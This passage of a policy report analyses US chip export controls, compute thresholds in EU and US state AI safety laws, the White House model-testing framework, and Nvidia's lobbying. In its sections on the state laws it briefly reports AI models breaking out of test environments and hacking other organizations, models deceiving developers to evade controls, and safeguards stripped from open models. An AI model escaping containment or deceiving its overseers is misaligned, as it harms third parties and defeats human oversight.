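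China was already spending heavily on its own equipment before anyone proposed the MATCH Act, and the Bureau of Industry and Security cited that effort as a reason for its December 2024 rule. A ban would increase Chinese toolmakers' sales more than Beijing's motivation, because chipmakers that now prefer ASML would have to buy Chinese machines and help improve them. A ban on etching and deposition tools could deprive allied companies of their market while delaying China only briefly. China is much further behind in lithography, and a ban there that includes parts and skilled servicing would probably gain several years before Chinese machines could replace the ones ASML has already sold.

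## Compute thresholds in AI safety laws and who falls outside them

Export controls are meant to keep chips and chipmaking machines away from particular countries. Since 2023, governments have also written safety rules for developers of powerful models, wherever their chips came from. A developer may have to test the model for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan or report accidents. Under most of these rules, whether a developer has such duties depends on how much compute it uses for training.

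### Why lawmakers count training compute

A developer can estimate training compute before building a model, from the number of chips it will use and for how long. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 3,000 H100s take a little over three months to perform 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold. Reaching 10^26, the threshold in American state laws, takes the same time with 30,000 H100s. At $2 an hour for each chip, the first run would cost about $14 million and the second about $140 million. A high threshold therefore excludes most universities and startups without naming them. It also gives regulators some warning, whereas testing for dangerous abilities requires a model that is at least partly trained.

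The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. BIS later used the figure for exports of model weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislatures kept the number.

Researchers disagree about how much regulators should rely on compute thresholds. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators use them as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, but not use them alone to decide which precautions a developer must take. Sara Hooker argued the same year that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work.

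One problem is distillation, training a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model gains much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. For example, DeepSeek published R1 along with six smaller models that it had trained on R1's output. A law can count the larger model's compute toward the smaller model's total, as BIS partly did in its control on weights, but a developer that uses a competitor's model may not know how much compute went into it.

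Compute used to run a model does not count toward these thresholds either. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have built models that reason at length before answering and usually do better with more time. A customer can therefore get better results from the same weights by paying for more compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, an older model that GPT-5 beat on most tests.

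Training methods also improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that continued, a developer in December 2026 would need about 4 × 10^24 operations to match what took 10^26 in October 2023. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, not how dangerous they are. But DeepSeek V3 used about a thirtieth of the American threshold and less than a third of the European one. Developers short of chips have the most reason to reduce the compute they need, so a compute threshold is especially likely to miss capable Chinese models.

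The number of models above a fixed threshold also grows. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that a moving threshold, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date, would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep a regulator's workload steady, but it would also exempt a model because someone else had trained a larger one, which does not make the exempted model any safer.

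### Thresholds and exclusions compared

| Rule | Compute threshold | Other test | Who or what falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 operations, as a presumption | The European Commission can designate models below it | Purely military, defense and national security uses; scientific research; open models below the threshold, from some duties |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Cheaper models; clusters below 10^20 operations per second |
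| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Governments; distilled models below the threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act (amended in 2026) | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, plus academic research at New York universities and the Empire AI consortium |
| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| White House testing framework (2026) | None | Classified test of cyber abilities; developers volunteer | Open-weight models |

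### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The developer may argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, for example because of its abilities or its number of users. This lets the Commission cover unusually efficient or distilled models case by case, if it is aware of them.

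Open models below the threshold are exempt from some requirements. If a developer publishes the weights under a free license, along with information about the model's architecture and use, it need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. According to the Act's preamble, open models support research and innovation and are already fairly transparent. The developer must still respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, so Llama 3.1 405B, at about four times the threshold, would not qualify, while a freely licensed model of DeepSeek V3's size would.

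These rules came out of a dispute in late 2023. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. They wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI, and they worried that strict rules would hold back European developers. Mistral, a French company founded that spring, had lobbied for this position with the help of Cédric O, an adviser to the company and former French digital minister. Germany also had its own developer, Aleph Alpha, to protect.

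The three governments got only part of what they wanted, because the final Act contains binding rules for every general-purpose model. But the heaviest duties apply only above a threshold that Mistral's first models were far below. Negotiators had discussed separate tiers for more and less powerful models before the three governments circulated their paper, so their pressure probably did more to lighten the lower tier than to create the two tiers.

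The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, even if a private company builds them. Helsing, a German company that makes AI for drones and fighter jets, can therefore sell a targeting system to an army without following the Act. According to the preamble, the exemption exists because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and because international law is better suited to regulating warfare. If the army later lends the system to the civilian police, the Act applies. The exemption requires exclusive use, so a general-purpose model that also has civilian customers is still covered by the Act.

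The research exclusion is meant to protect scientific freedom. It covers systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as most testing and development before a product reaches the market. A company that trains a very powerful model and uses it only inside its own laboratories may therefore have few duties under the Act, although an internal model can still escape its developer's control or help build the next one. American state laws are stricter about internal use. In New York, for example, large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from such use.

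### SB 1047 and the duty to know who is renting

California came close to regulating cloud companies as well as developers. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required the operator of a large computing cluster to identify any customer that used enough computing power to train a covered model, ask about its business purpose and assess whether it planned to train such a model. The operator would also have had to be able to shut down the machines the customer was using.

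Export law has no comparable duty for data centers inside the United States. But the bill would have affected few operators. It covered only clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, which takes between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s, depending on the number format. At 40 percent of peak speed, such a cluster performs 10^26 operations in about a month. A cluster of 25,000 H100s could do the same in four months, and its operator would not have had to check its customers. Even the cluster that Tencent rented in Japan would have been too small for the bill to cover if it had been in California.

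Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He objected to size thresholds in general and did not single out the cluster provisions.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold and drops the duties for cluster operators. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, drew on a report in which experts convened by Newsom after the veto emphasized transparency by developers. That explains the new law's focus, but it is a weak reason to leave out cloud companies, because the state could also learn from their customer records who was training large models. New York's law leaves them out too. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*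 (2026), companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models are not "frontier developers".

### Who escapes the state laws

California's SB 53 became the model for New York and Illinois. In all three states, anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a detailed safety framework and follow it. Illinois also requires these large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

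New York originally used a different test in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. That version applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models, according to JD Supra. Hochul signed it on condition that lawmakers amend it, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed the amended version in March 2026. Hochul said the switch to revenue was meant to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to the National Law Review.

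The change helps developers with a lot of money but few sales. Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. If such a company trained a model above the threshold, the old test would probably have covered it in full, but under the new one it would have only the basic duties. Those duties are also weakly enforced, because in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the civil penalties for failing to publish a document or report an incident apply only to large developers. The Senate text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same limit. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that laws select companies by their spending on AI research and development, which would cover a rich startup before it had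 any revenue.

The amendments to New York's law also removed distilled models from its coverage. The original version covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final definition leaves such models out. Legislators probably made this change, again, to match California's law, which does not mention distilled models. Uniformity with California meant a large sacrifice here, because a clause like the old one would have dealt with one of the best-known weaknesses of compute thresholds.

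People who modify someone else's model also fall outside these laws. New York counts a developer as a frontier developer only if it itself uses, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. Removing the safeguards from a downloaded open model takes almost no compute, as the Llama 2 experiment showed. Similarly, the European Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the changes take more than a third of the original training compute.

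New York also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that runs shared computers for universities, and accredited universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI. The clause includes no reason for the exemption. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that SB 53 has no such exception. An exception makes little difference for now, since few universities could spend $140 million on a training run, but New York's will matter more as computing gets cheaper.

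All three laws apply only to "nongovernmental" organizations and individuals, so a national laboratory that trained its own frontier model would have no duties under them. The laws also exclude lawful federal activity from their definition of catastrophic risk, so OpenAI would not have to assess the dangers of lawful military uses of its models. The Constitution limits states' power to regulate the federal government, so they had little choice about exempting federal agencies, but it does not stop them from regulating their own.

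The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Under New York's text, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model only if it results in death or injury, which may happen months after the theft. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had broken out of test environments and hacked other organizations. If nobody was injured and the damage stayed below $1 billion, a developer would have to report such an event only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

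The three states can correct some of this later. New York and Illinois will publish annual reports that may recommend changes to the law, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. Each legislature would still have to pass any changes, whereas the European Commission can change its threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

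### The White House testing framework

The federal government replaced compute thresholds with a test of ability. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed in early June, directed agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory license.

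A benchmark can catch models that a compute threshold might miss, such as distilled models, efficient models, and models that do well because they run for longer. But this benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon might not qualify. The benchmark is also secret, so outsiders can't check whether the threshold is sensible.

The exemption for open-weight models is in the framework that officials showed to AI companies at the White House on August 4. The order itself does not mention these models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two terms. It also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost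 ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption, and The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* added that it covers Chinese models. These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources. The framework was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models.

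Officials do not appear to have given a public reason for the exemption, but others have defended it. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said a framework based on voluntary cooperation "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) argues that open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties, so treating them alike would create paperwork without equal protection. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI.

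Hoefer is right that Moonshot would be unlikely to volunteer, but his argument does not explain why the framework leaves out open models from American companies, which could volunteer as easily as developers of closed ones. Testing before release is also more useful for an open model, because its developer cannot withdraw the weights afterward. The government can test Kimi K3 without Moonshot's cooperation once the model is public, and federal evaluators tested DeepSeek's models in 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Anthropic would benefit from such a rule because it sells closed models that compete with free ones.

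Since participation is voluntary, the exemption does not release anyone from a legal duty. It mainly means the government has no regular way to examine an American open-weight model before everyone can download it.

A later agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, applies to companies rather than models. Six companies signed it on September 29, 2026, promising internal controls, outside auditors and reviews by an independent board committee. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not appear to apply to the rest of the industry. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed at a December 3 meeting to hire external auditors by the end of the year.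 Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have all published open-weight models, so the auditors may examine some models that the testing framework leaves out.

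## How political pressure creates and removes exemptions

Congress passes a defense bill every year, so lawmakers attach measures to it that might never get a vote of their own. In 2025, Nvidia tried to keep new chip controls out of the bill and succeeded. It tried again in 2026, when the proposed controls were stricter, and by early December it seemed about to fail.

### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or any other country under a US arms embargo. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren sponsored it. The Senate passed it in October 2025, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026), but negotiators left it out of the final defense bill two months later.

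Congress rejected a chip export bill that would have put American customers such as Microsoft and Amazon ahead of Chinese buyers. The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill* reports that both companies, which are among Nvidia's largest customers, supported the bill. Nvidia said the bill was unnecessary because the company would not deprive American customers of chips. The White House also lobbied against the bill, and its opposition may have mattered more than Nvidia's.

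On December 3, 2025, Jensen Huang met Trump and, separately, a group of Republican senators. He argued that restrictions had not slowed China and that Chinese buyers would not accept degraded chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). He was already praising lawmakers that day for leaving out the Act, so the earlier months of lobbying probably had more influence than the visit. Five days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

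BIS then adopted a weaker version of the Act's main idea. Its January 2026 rule requires that H200 sales to China not delay orders from American customers. BIS can drop this condition whenever it revises the policy, whereas only Congress could have removed the legal duty in the Act.

### Nvidia's money and contacts

Nvidia's federal lobbying spending rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and its lobbyists increased from four to 34, according to filings cited in CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose board includes Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spent a record $1.8 million in 2025. CBS puts the whole effort at nearly $10.5 million but doesn't break down the total, and the two figures for 2025 add up to about $6.8 million.

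Senator Banks said in December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the GAIN AI Act. That is about what the company spent on all its federal lobbying in 2025, so it probably spent less on this one bill. Even $5 million is small compared with Nvidia's licensed China sales, which averaged more than that every five hours in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

Nvidia also had unusual access to officials. Three people told CBS that Teter was in regular contact with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler. Two of them said he sometimes called several times a day. An Nvidia spokesperson said Teter "engages in respectful back-and-forth" on issues that matter to the company.

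The July 2025 reversal on the H20 is the clearest example of what access could achieve. Mint's *With billions at risk, Nvidia CEO buys his way out* reports that Huang told Trump the restrictions would push China toward self-reliance and said Nvidia would invest as much as $500 billion in the United States. The administration allowed the sales shortly after the two men met. Trump later asked for 20% of the revenue, and Huang offered 15%. Beijing responded by approving a $35 billion deal between American makers of chip-design software and freezing an inquiry into Nvidia, hoping Huang would keep lobbying.

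Nvidia also tried to change the conditions of the H200 licenses. In January 2026 officials were considering whether to make sellers identify their cloud customers before shipping, and to vet any customer that bought more than a few thousand chips. Teter called the identification requirement a deal-killer, and the company wanted to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips. On a call, he told the officials that he was in a meeting with Trump and Huang, and said of the president, "He wants this to go fast." Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays this account from a Semafor report that cited unnamed sources. BIS said that agencies routinely discuss license conditions with companies, and that four departments approve the final versions.

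Representative Gregory Meeks has pointed out that Nvidia's reported $25 million gift toward the White House ballroom came months before the H200 decision, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. It is fair to ask whether the gift influenced the decision, but the timing does not show that it did.

### Commerce against the rest of the cabinet

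Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips. BIS began investigating it in 2024, and the Justice Department is now examining whether it broke export control laws. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

In late summer 2025, Teter called Kessler to ask about the investigation, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance*. The Justice Department took over later that year, and some of its officials reportedly worried that Kessler's contact with Nvidia had compromised the case. Commerce says Kessler never ordered anyone to share information with the company. Nvidia says it wanted to provide information and help stop illegal shipments.

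BIS could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List without waiting for a criminal case. Suppliers would then have had to apply for licenses to sell it chips. In the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted the listing for months. "Commerce has the pen," he said on November 13.

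Axios, citing six unnamed sources, reports that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on November 5, and that Lutnick and Kessler resisted carrying it out. Lutnick reportedly warned at the November meeting that the controls would start a trade war with China. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other claims.

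Under the EAR, a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury adds companies to the Entity List by majority vote. The three member departments Bessent named could have outvoted Commerce under this rule. But Commerce chairs the committee and its bureau BIS publishes the listings, so Commerce has many ways to delay a listing. Removing a company takes a unanimous vote, which gives companies a strong reason to fight a listing before it happens.

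Senator John Kennedy said that Commerce had "greenlit" $4 billion in sales to Megaspeed. This probably overstates Commerce's role, since most chips bound for Southeast Asia needed no license at the time. But the department's delay in listing Megaspeed had much the same effect as an exemption for one buyer.

On October 29, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang was working for China, which Beijing denies. The Commerce Department issued the remote access rule 18 days later. On November 23, it added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

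BIS could hardly have written such a detailed rule in 18 days, so the scandal probably affected its timing more than its contents. Before the rule was released, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that it could help Commerce answer its critics. According to Eastland, Commerce issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. If so, they took control of the decision, even though Commerce still wrote the text.

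Lutnick may have sincerely feared Chinese retaliation, but House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family influenced him. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure in the Megaspeed case.

### A rule suspended in exchange for rare earths

China had already shown that retaliation could remove an American rule. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklists to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed companies, which had been using legally separate affiliates to avoid the restrictions. BIS adds the listed owners' stakes together, so exports to a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another would need a license. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply, even if they come from the owner with the smaller stake.

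The rule was in force for about six weeks. In the truce of October 30, 2025, Washington agreed to suspend it and Beijing agreed to suspend its restrictions on rare earths, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*. BIS then suspended the rule for a year, until November 9, 2026.

The rule did not return on that date. Bessent had announced in September that the truce would continue until January 10, 2027, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the suspension to the same date. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no policy reason for the extension and says that BIS did not consider the public comments on the rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the extension to the truce. China also announced on November 9 that it would extend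 its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

The suspension matters little for the most advanced AI chips, which already need a license for any Chinese-owned buyer, wherever it operates. It matters more for items without that worldwide requirement, including many of the parts and tools that a listed chipmaker's subsidiaries might buy.

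BIS suspended the rule because the US government wanted rare earths, and this cause is clearer than for most exemptions. BIS has not said that subsidiaries became safer customers, and company lobbying is not needed to explain the decision. Because retaliation worked against this control, Beijing has a reason to retaliate against the next one.

### Why an exemption is easier to win than repeal

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members have little at stake. Nvidia can gain billions from one change in licensing policy. If critics of such a change are right, it somewhat increases the risk to everyone else, but few people will lobby to prevent that. George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation tends to serve the industry it regulates, which is now usually called regulatory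 capture.

Exemptions suit this kind of lobbying better than repeal. Repealing the chip controls would have meant announcing that China could buy any chip, which would have united supporters of the controls. Licensing the H200 let the administration say it still withheld the best chips. BIS could also make the change without a vote in Congress, and it decided each application confidentially.

Exemptions often depend on technical details that companies know better than the officials they are trying to persuade. Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that tracking the location of its chips would require entirely new technology. Former staffers told Semafor that the company counted on most aides lacking the technical background to dispute its claims. One said their committee had spent six months correcting what Nvidia told other offices.

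Critics of the industry have fewer resources and can face pressure themselves. In August 2025 Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote online that Nvidia was arming China's military. Hammond says Nvidia then emailed his boss to complain that the foundation was not living up to its pro-innovation ideals, according to Hindustan Times' *He Was Jensen Huang’s ‘Pit Bull’ in D.C. Now He’s Playing Defense*.

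Olson's theory fits the GAIN AI Act imperfectly, because Microsoft and Amazon also had concentrated interests but lost. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues studied 98 policy issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that resources explained outcomes poorly, while defenders of existing policy had a large advantage. Nvidia had that advantage in 2025 because it only needed Congress to leave the law unchanged.

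Repeal can be the easier course when a rule has many opponents and few defenders, as the AI Diffusion Rule did.

### How the 2027 defense bill changed course

Nvidia had the same advantage in 2026, but the bills had advanced before the Megaspeed scandal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the AI Overwatch Act in January, and the Senate's defense bill included a version of it in July. In late September Nvidia and AMD pressed the administration to get the chip provisions removed or changed, according to a Politico report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. They had reason to hope that the previous year's method would work again.

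Then the scandal broke, and on November 3 Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They take control in January. The Business Times argues that the result gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms of the controls before then. House Speaker Mike Johnson and his likely successor, the Democrat Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the defense bill.

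The sponsors came from both parties. Banks and Warren sponsored Overwatch, and Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster sponsored the Chip Security Act. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts sponsored the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. Banks, Warren and Ricketts cited the Nvidia scandal when they called for their bills to pass.

The White House also changed its approach. In January David Sacks had endorsed a post that accused Overwatch of limiting Trump's authority. The activist Laura Loomer warned that Jeffries could use the bill to "greenlight" sales to China, although it let Congress block licenses, not grant them. Representative Brian Mast, the bill's House sponsor, dismissed such criticism as "NVIDIA's lobbying talking points". The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that by November the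 White House was adding its own provisions to the bill, though Trump had not endorsed it.

Trump had not turned against Nvidia. After Huang resigned on November 12, Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the board to reinstate him, and it did so 11 days after he resigned. But Trump had repeatedly said he opposed selling Blackwell chips to China, so he could accept a ban on those sales without giving up the H200 policy.

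On December 1, after years of denials, Huang told House lawmakers that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. He maintained in writing that the company had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026) reports that Teter testified the next day and that Meeks concluded nobody was really in charge of export compliance at Nvidia. The company says it has an export compliance team and is adding more safeguards. Meeks's complaint matters because several exemptions in the November rule depend on sellers to check their customers and report to BIS.

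Senator Tim Scott approved the bills on December 3. He was the last person whose approval they needed. As of December 4, however, negotiators had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

The scandal and the elections came within days of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. They likely explain why House leaders supported chip provisions missing from their own bill, and why the White House did not get them removed as it had a year earlier. They do not explain why the Senate had included chip provisions in July.

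### What Overwatch and the Chip Security Act require

As introduced in the House, the AI Overwatch Act would require Commerce to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain chip licenses for China and other countries of concern. Congress could then block a license by enacting a joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The procedure follows the one for large arms sales.

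Congress would rarely succeed in blocking a license this way, because the president can veto the resolution. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if all the new Democratic members voted to override, they would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In 2019 both chambers voted to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia and other countries, Trump vetoed the resolutions, and Congress failed to override him.

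Advance notice to the committees may therefore matter more than the power to block licenses. Mast published the H200 approvals in November 2026, months after BIS had granted them. Under Overwatch, committees would have learned of the covered licenses in time to object.

The version headed for the defense bill also bans some sales outright. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. The final text will show which is right. BIS already presumes that it will refuse licenses for the B200, so the ban would mainly stop the administration from reversing that policy. Under the ban Eastland describes, BIS could keep licensing the H200, the chip at the center of the dispute.

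Overwatch's remote access provisions, which Senator Dave McCormick supports, are meant to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centers. They could give BIS clearer authority for parts of its November rule, especially the 90-day deadline for existing customers, and they would be harder to withdraw than a rule. Eastland describes them as covering overseas data centers, so a Chinese company might still be able to rent chips in a data center in Virginia.

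The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. One known tracking method uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the answer takes:

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

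Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A chip in Johor, next to Singapore, could answer a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip. A smuggler could delay an answer but not speed it up, so a chip in Shenzhen could not appear to be in Johor unless someone had extracted its key. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, but its failure to answer would be a warning sign.

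Inventory monitoring could be much weaker if Commerce accepted paper records kept by the owner. The Act's effect will depend partly on how the department writes the requirement, which gives chipmakers another chance to lobby.

### Where lobbying explains an exemption

Almost every case involved political pressure, but that alone does not show that the pressure caused the outcome. For each exemption or gap, the table compares the evidence that company lobbying produced it with the main alternative explanations.

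| Exemption or gap | Main alternative explanation | Evidence that company lobbying caused it |
|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800, 2022–2023 | Drafters may not have foreseen them, and rewriting a rule takes time | Weak |
| H20 sales, resumed in 2025 | Belief that sales keep China dependent on American chips; trade diplomacy | Strong |
| H200 licenses, 2026 | The same belief, and revenue for the government | Substantial, but the effect on particular conditions is unknown |
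| Foreign cloud rentals until 2026 | Doubts about legal authority; difficulty of identifying customers | Inferred |
| Recommendation systems, 2026 | BIS considers them low-risk | None public |
| Published weights, 2025 | Free speech and benefits to research | Weak |
| Allied toolmakers, 2024 | Allies' own controls and diplomacy | Inferred |
| Subsidiaries of listed companies | Bargain with China | Not needed to explain it |

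Nvidia reported spending only $90,000 on lobbying in 2022, so its lobbying is unlikely to have produced the link-speed condition that let it sell the A800. Industry groups also lobbied, but an ordinary drafting failure is enough to explain the loophole.

The statute had not changed when BIS restricted rentals from foreign data centers in November 2026, so legal limits do not explain why it waited until then. Waiting had become politically riskier. The Information reported that Nvidia had been one of the strongest opponents of curbs on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers, according to The Korea Times. It is plausible that Nvidia influenced the delay, but BIS had also held back under Biden.

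Free speech is relevant only to model weights. Open-model developers benefited from the exclusion of published models, but the prospect of a lawsuit and BIS's own policy reasons make it easier to explain the exclusion without attributing it to lobbying.

The cost of verification was a real obstacle to some controls, but Nvidia seems to have exaggerated it for tracking. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that it would require overseas "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI chips, to adopt software that can track the location of Nvidia processors. Nvidia says the technology is new, and software run by a customer may be easier to fool than a check built into the chip. But the company announced the requirement within a month of the scandal, and little more than a year after telling Congress that tracking could not be done.

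Sincere disagreement over strategy is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because lobbying often works by changing what officials believe. Axios reports that Huang largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips was good for national security. A former Commerce official told CBS that the department came to put Nvidia's success ahead of national security. The legal scholar James Kwak calls a related process "cultural capture", in which regulators can adopt an industry's outlook without acting corruptly, because they share its assumptions or admire its leaders.

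Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that anyone alleging capture should show that policy moved away from the public interest, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. The H20 case meets only part of that test. Huang asked for the sales, negotiated the price and got them, so his lobbying very probably helped cause the exemption. Whether the exemption harmed the public interest depends on whether American chips slow Huawei's progress more than they help Chinese developers, which was disputed from the beginning.

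The most useful evidence on the H200 would be drafts of the license conditions from before and after Nvidia's calls. If officials raised the vetting threshold after Teter objected, the drafts would show what the company's pressure changed, and perhaps whether the officials had their own reasons for the change. On November 12 Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, both Democrats, told Lutnick to preserve all his records on decisions about Nvidia's exports. Their party will be able to subpoena those records in January.

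## Whether leaving out strong controls weakens the whole regime

Critics often assume that a regime fails if the government leaves out its most effective control, because a determined rival will use whatever remains open. Representative Lawler's description of cloud rentals as the "weakest link" reflects this assumption.

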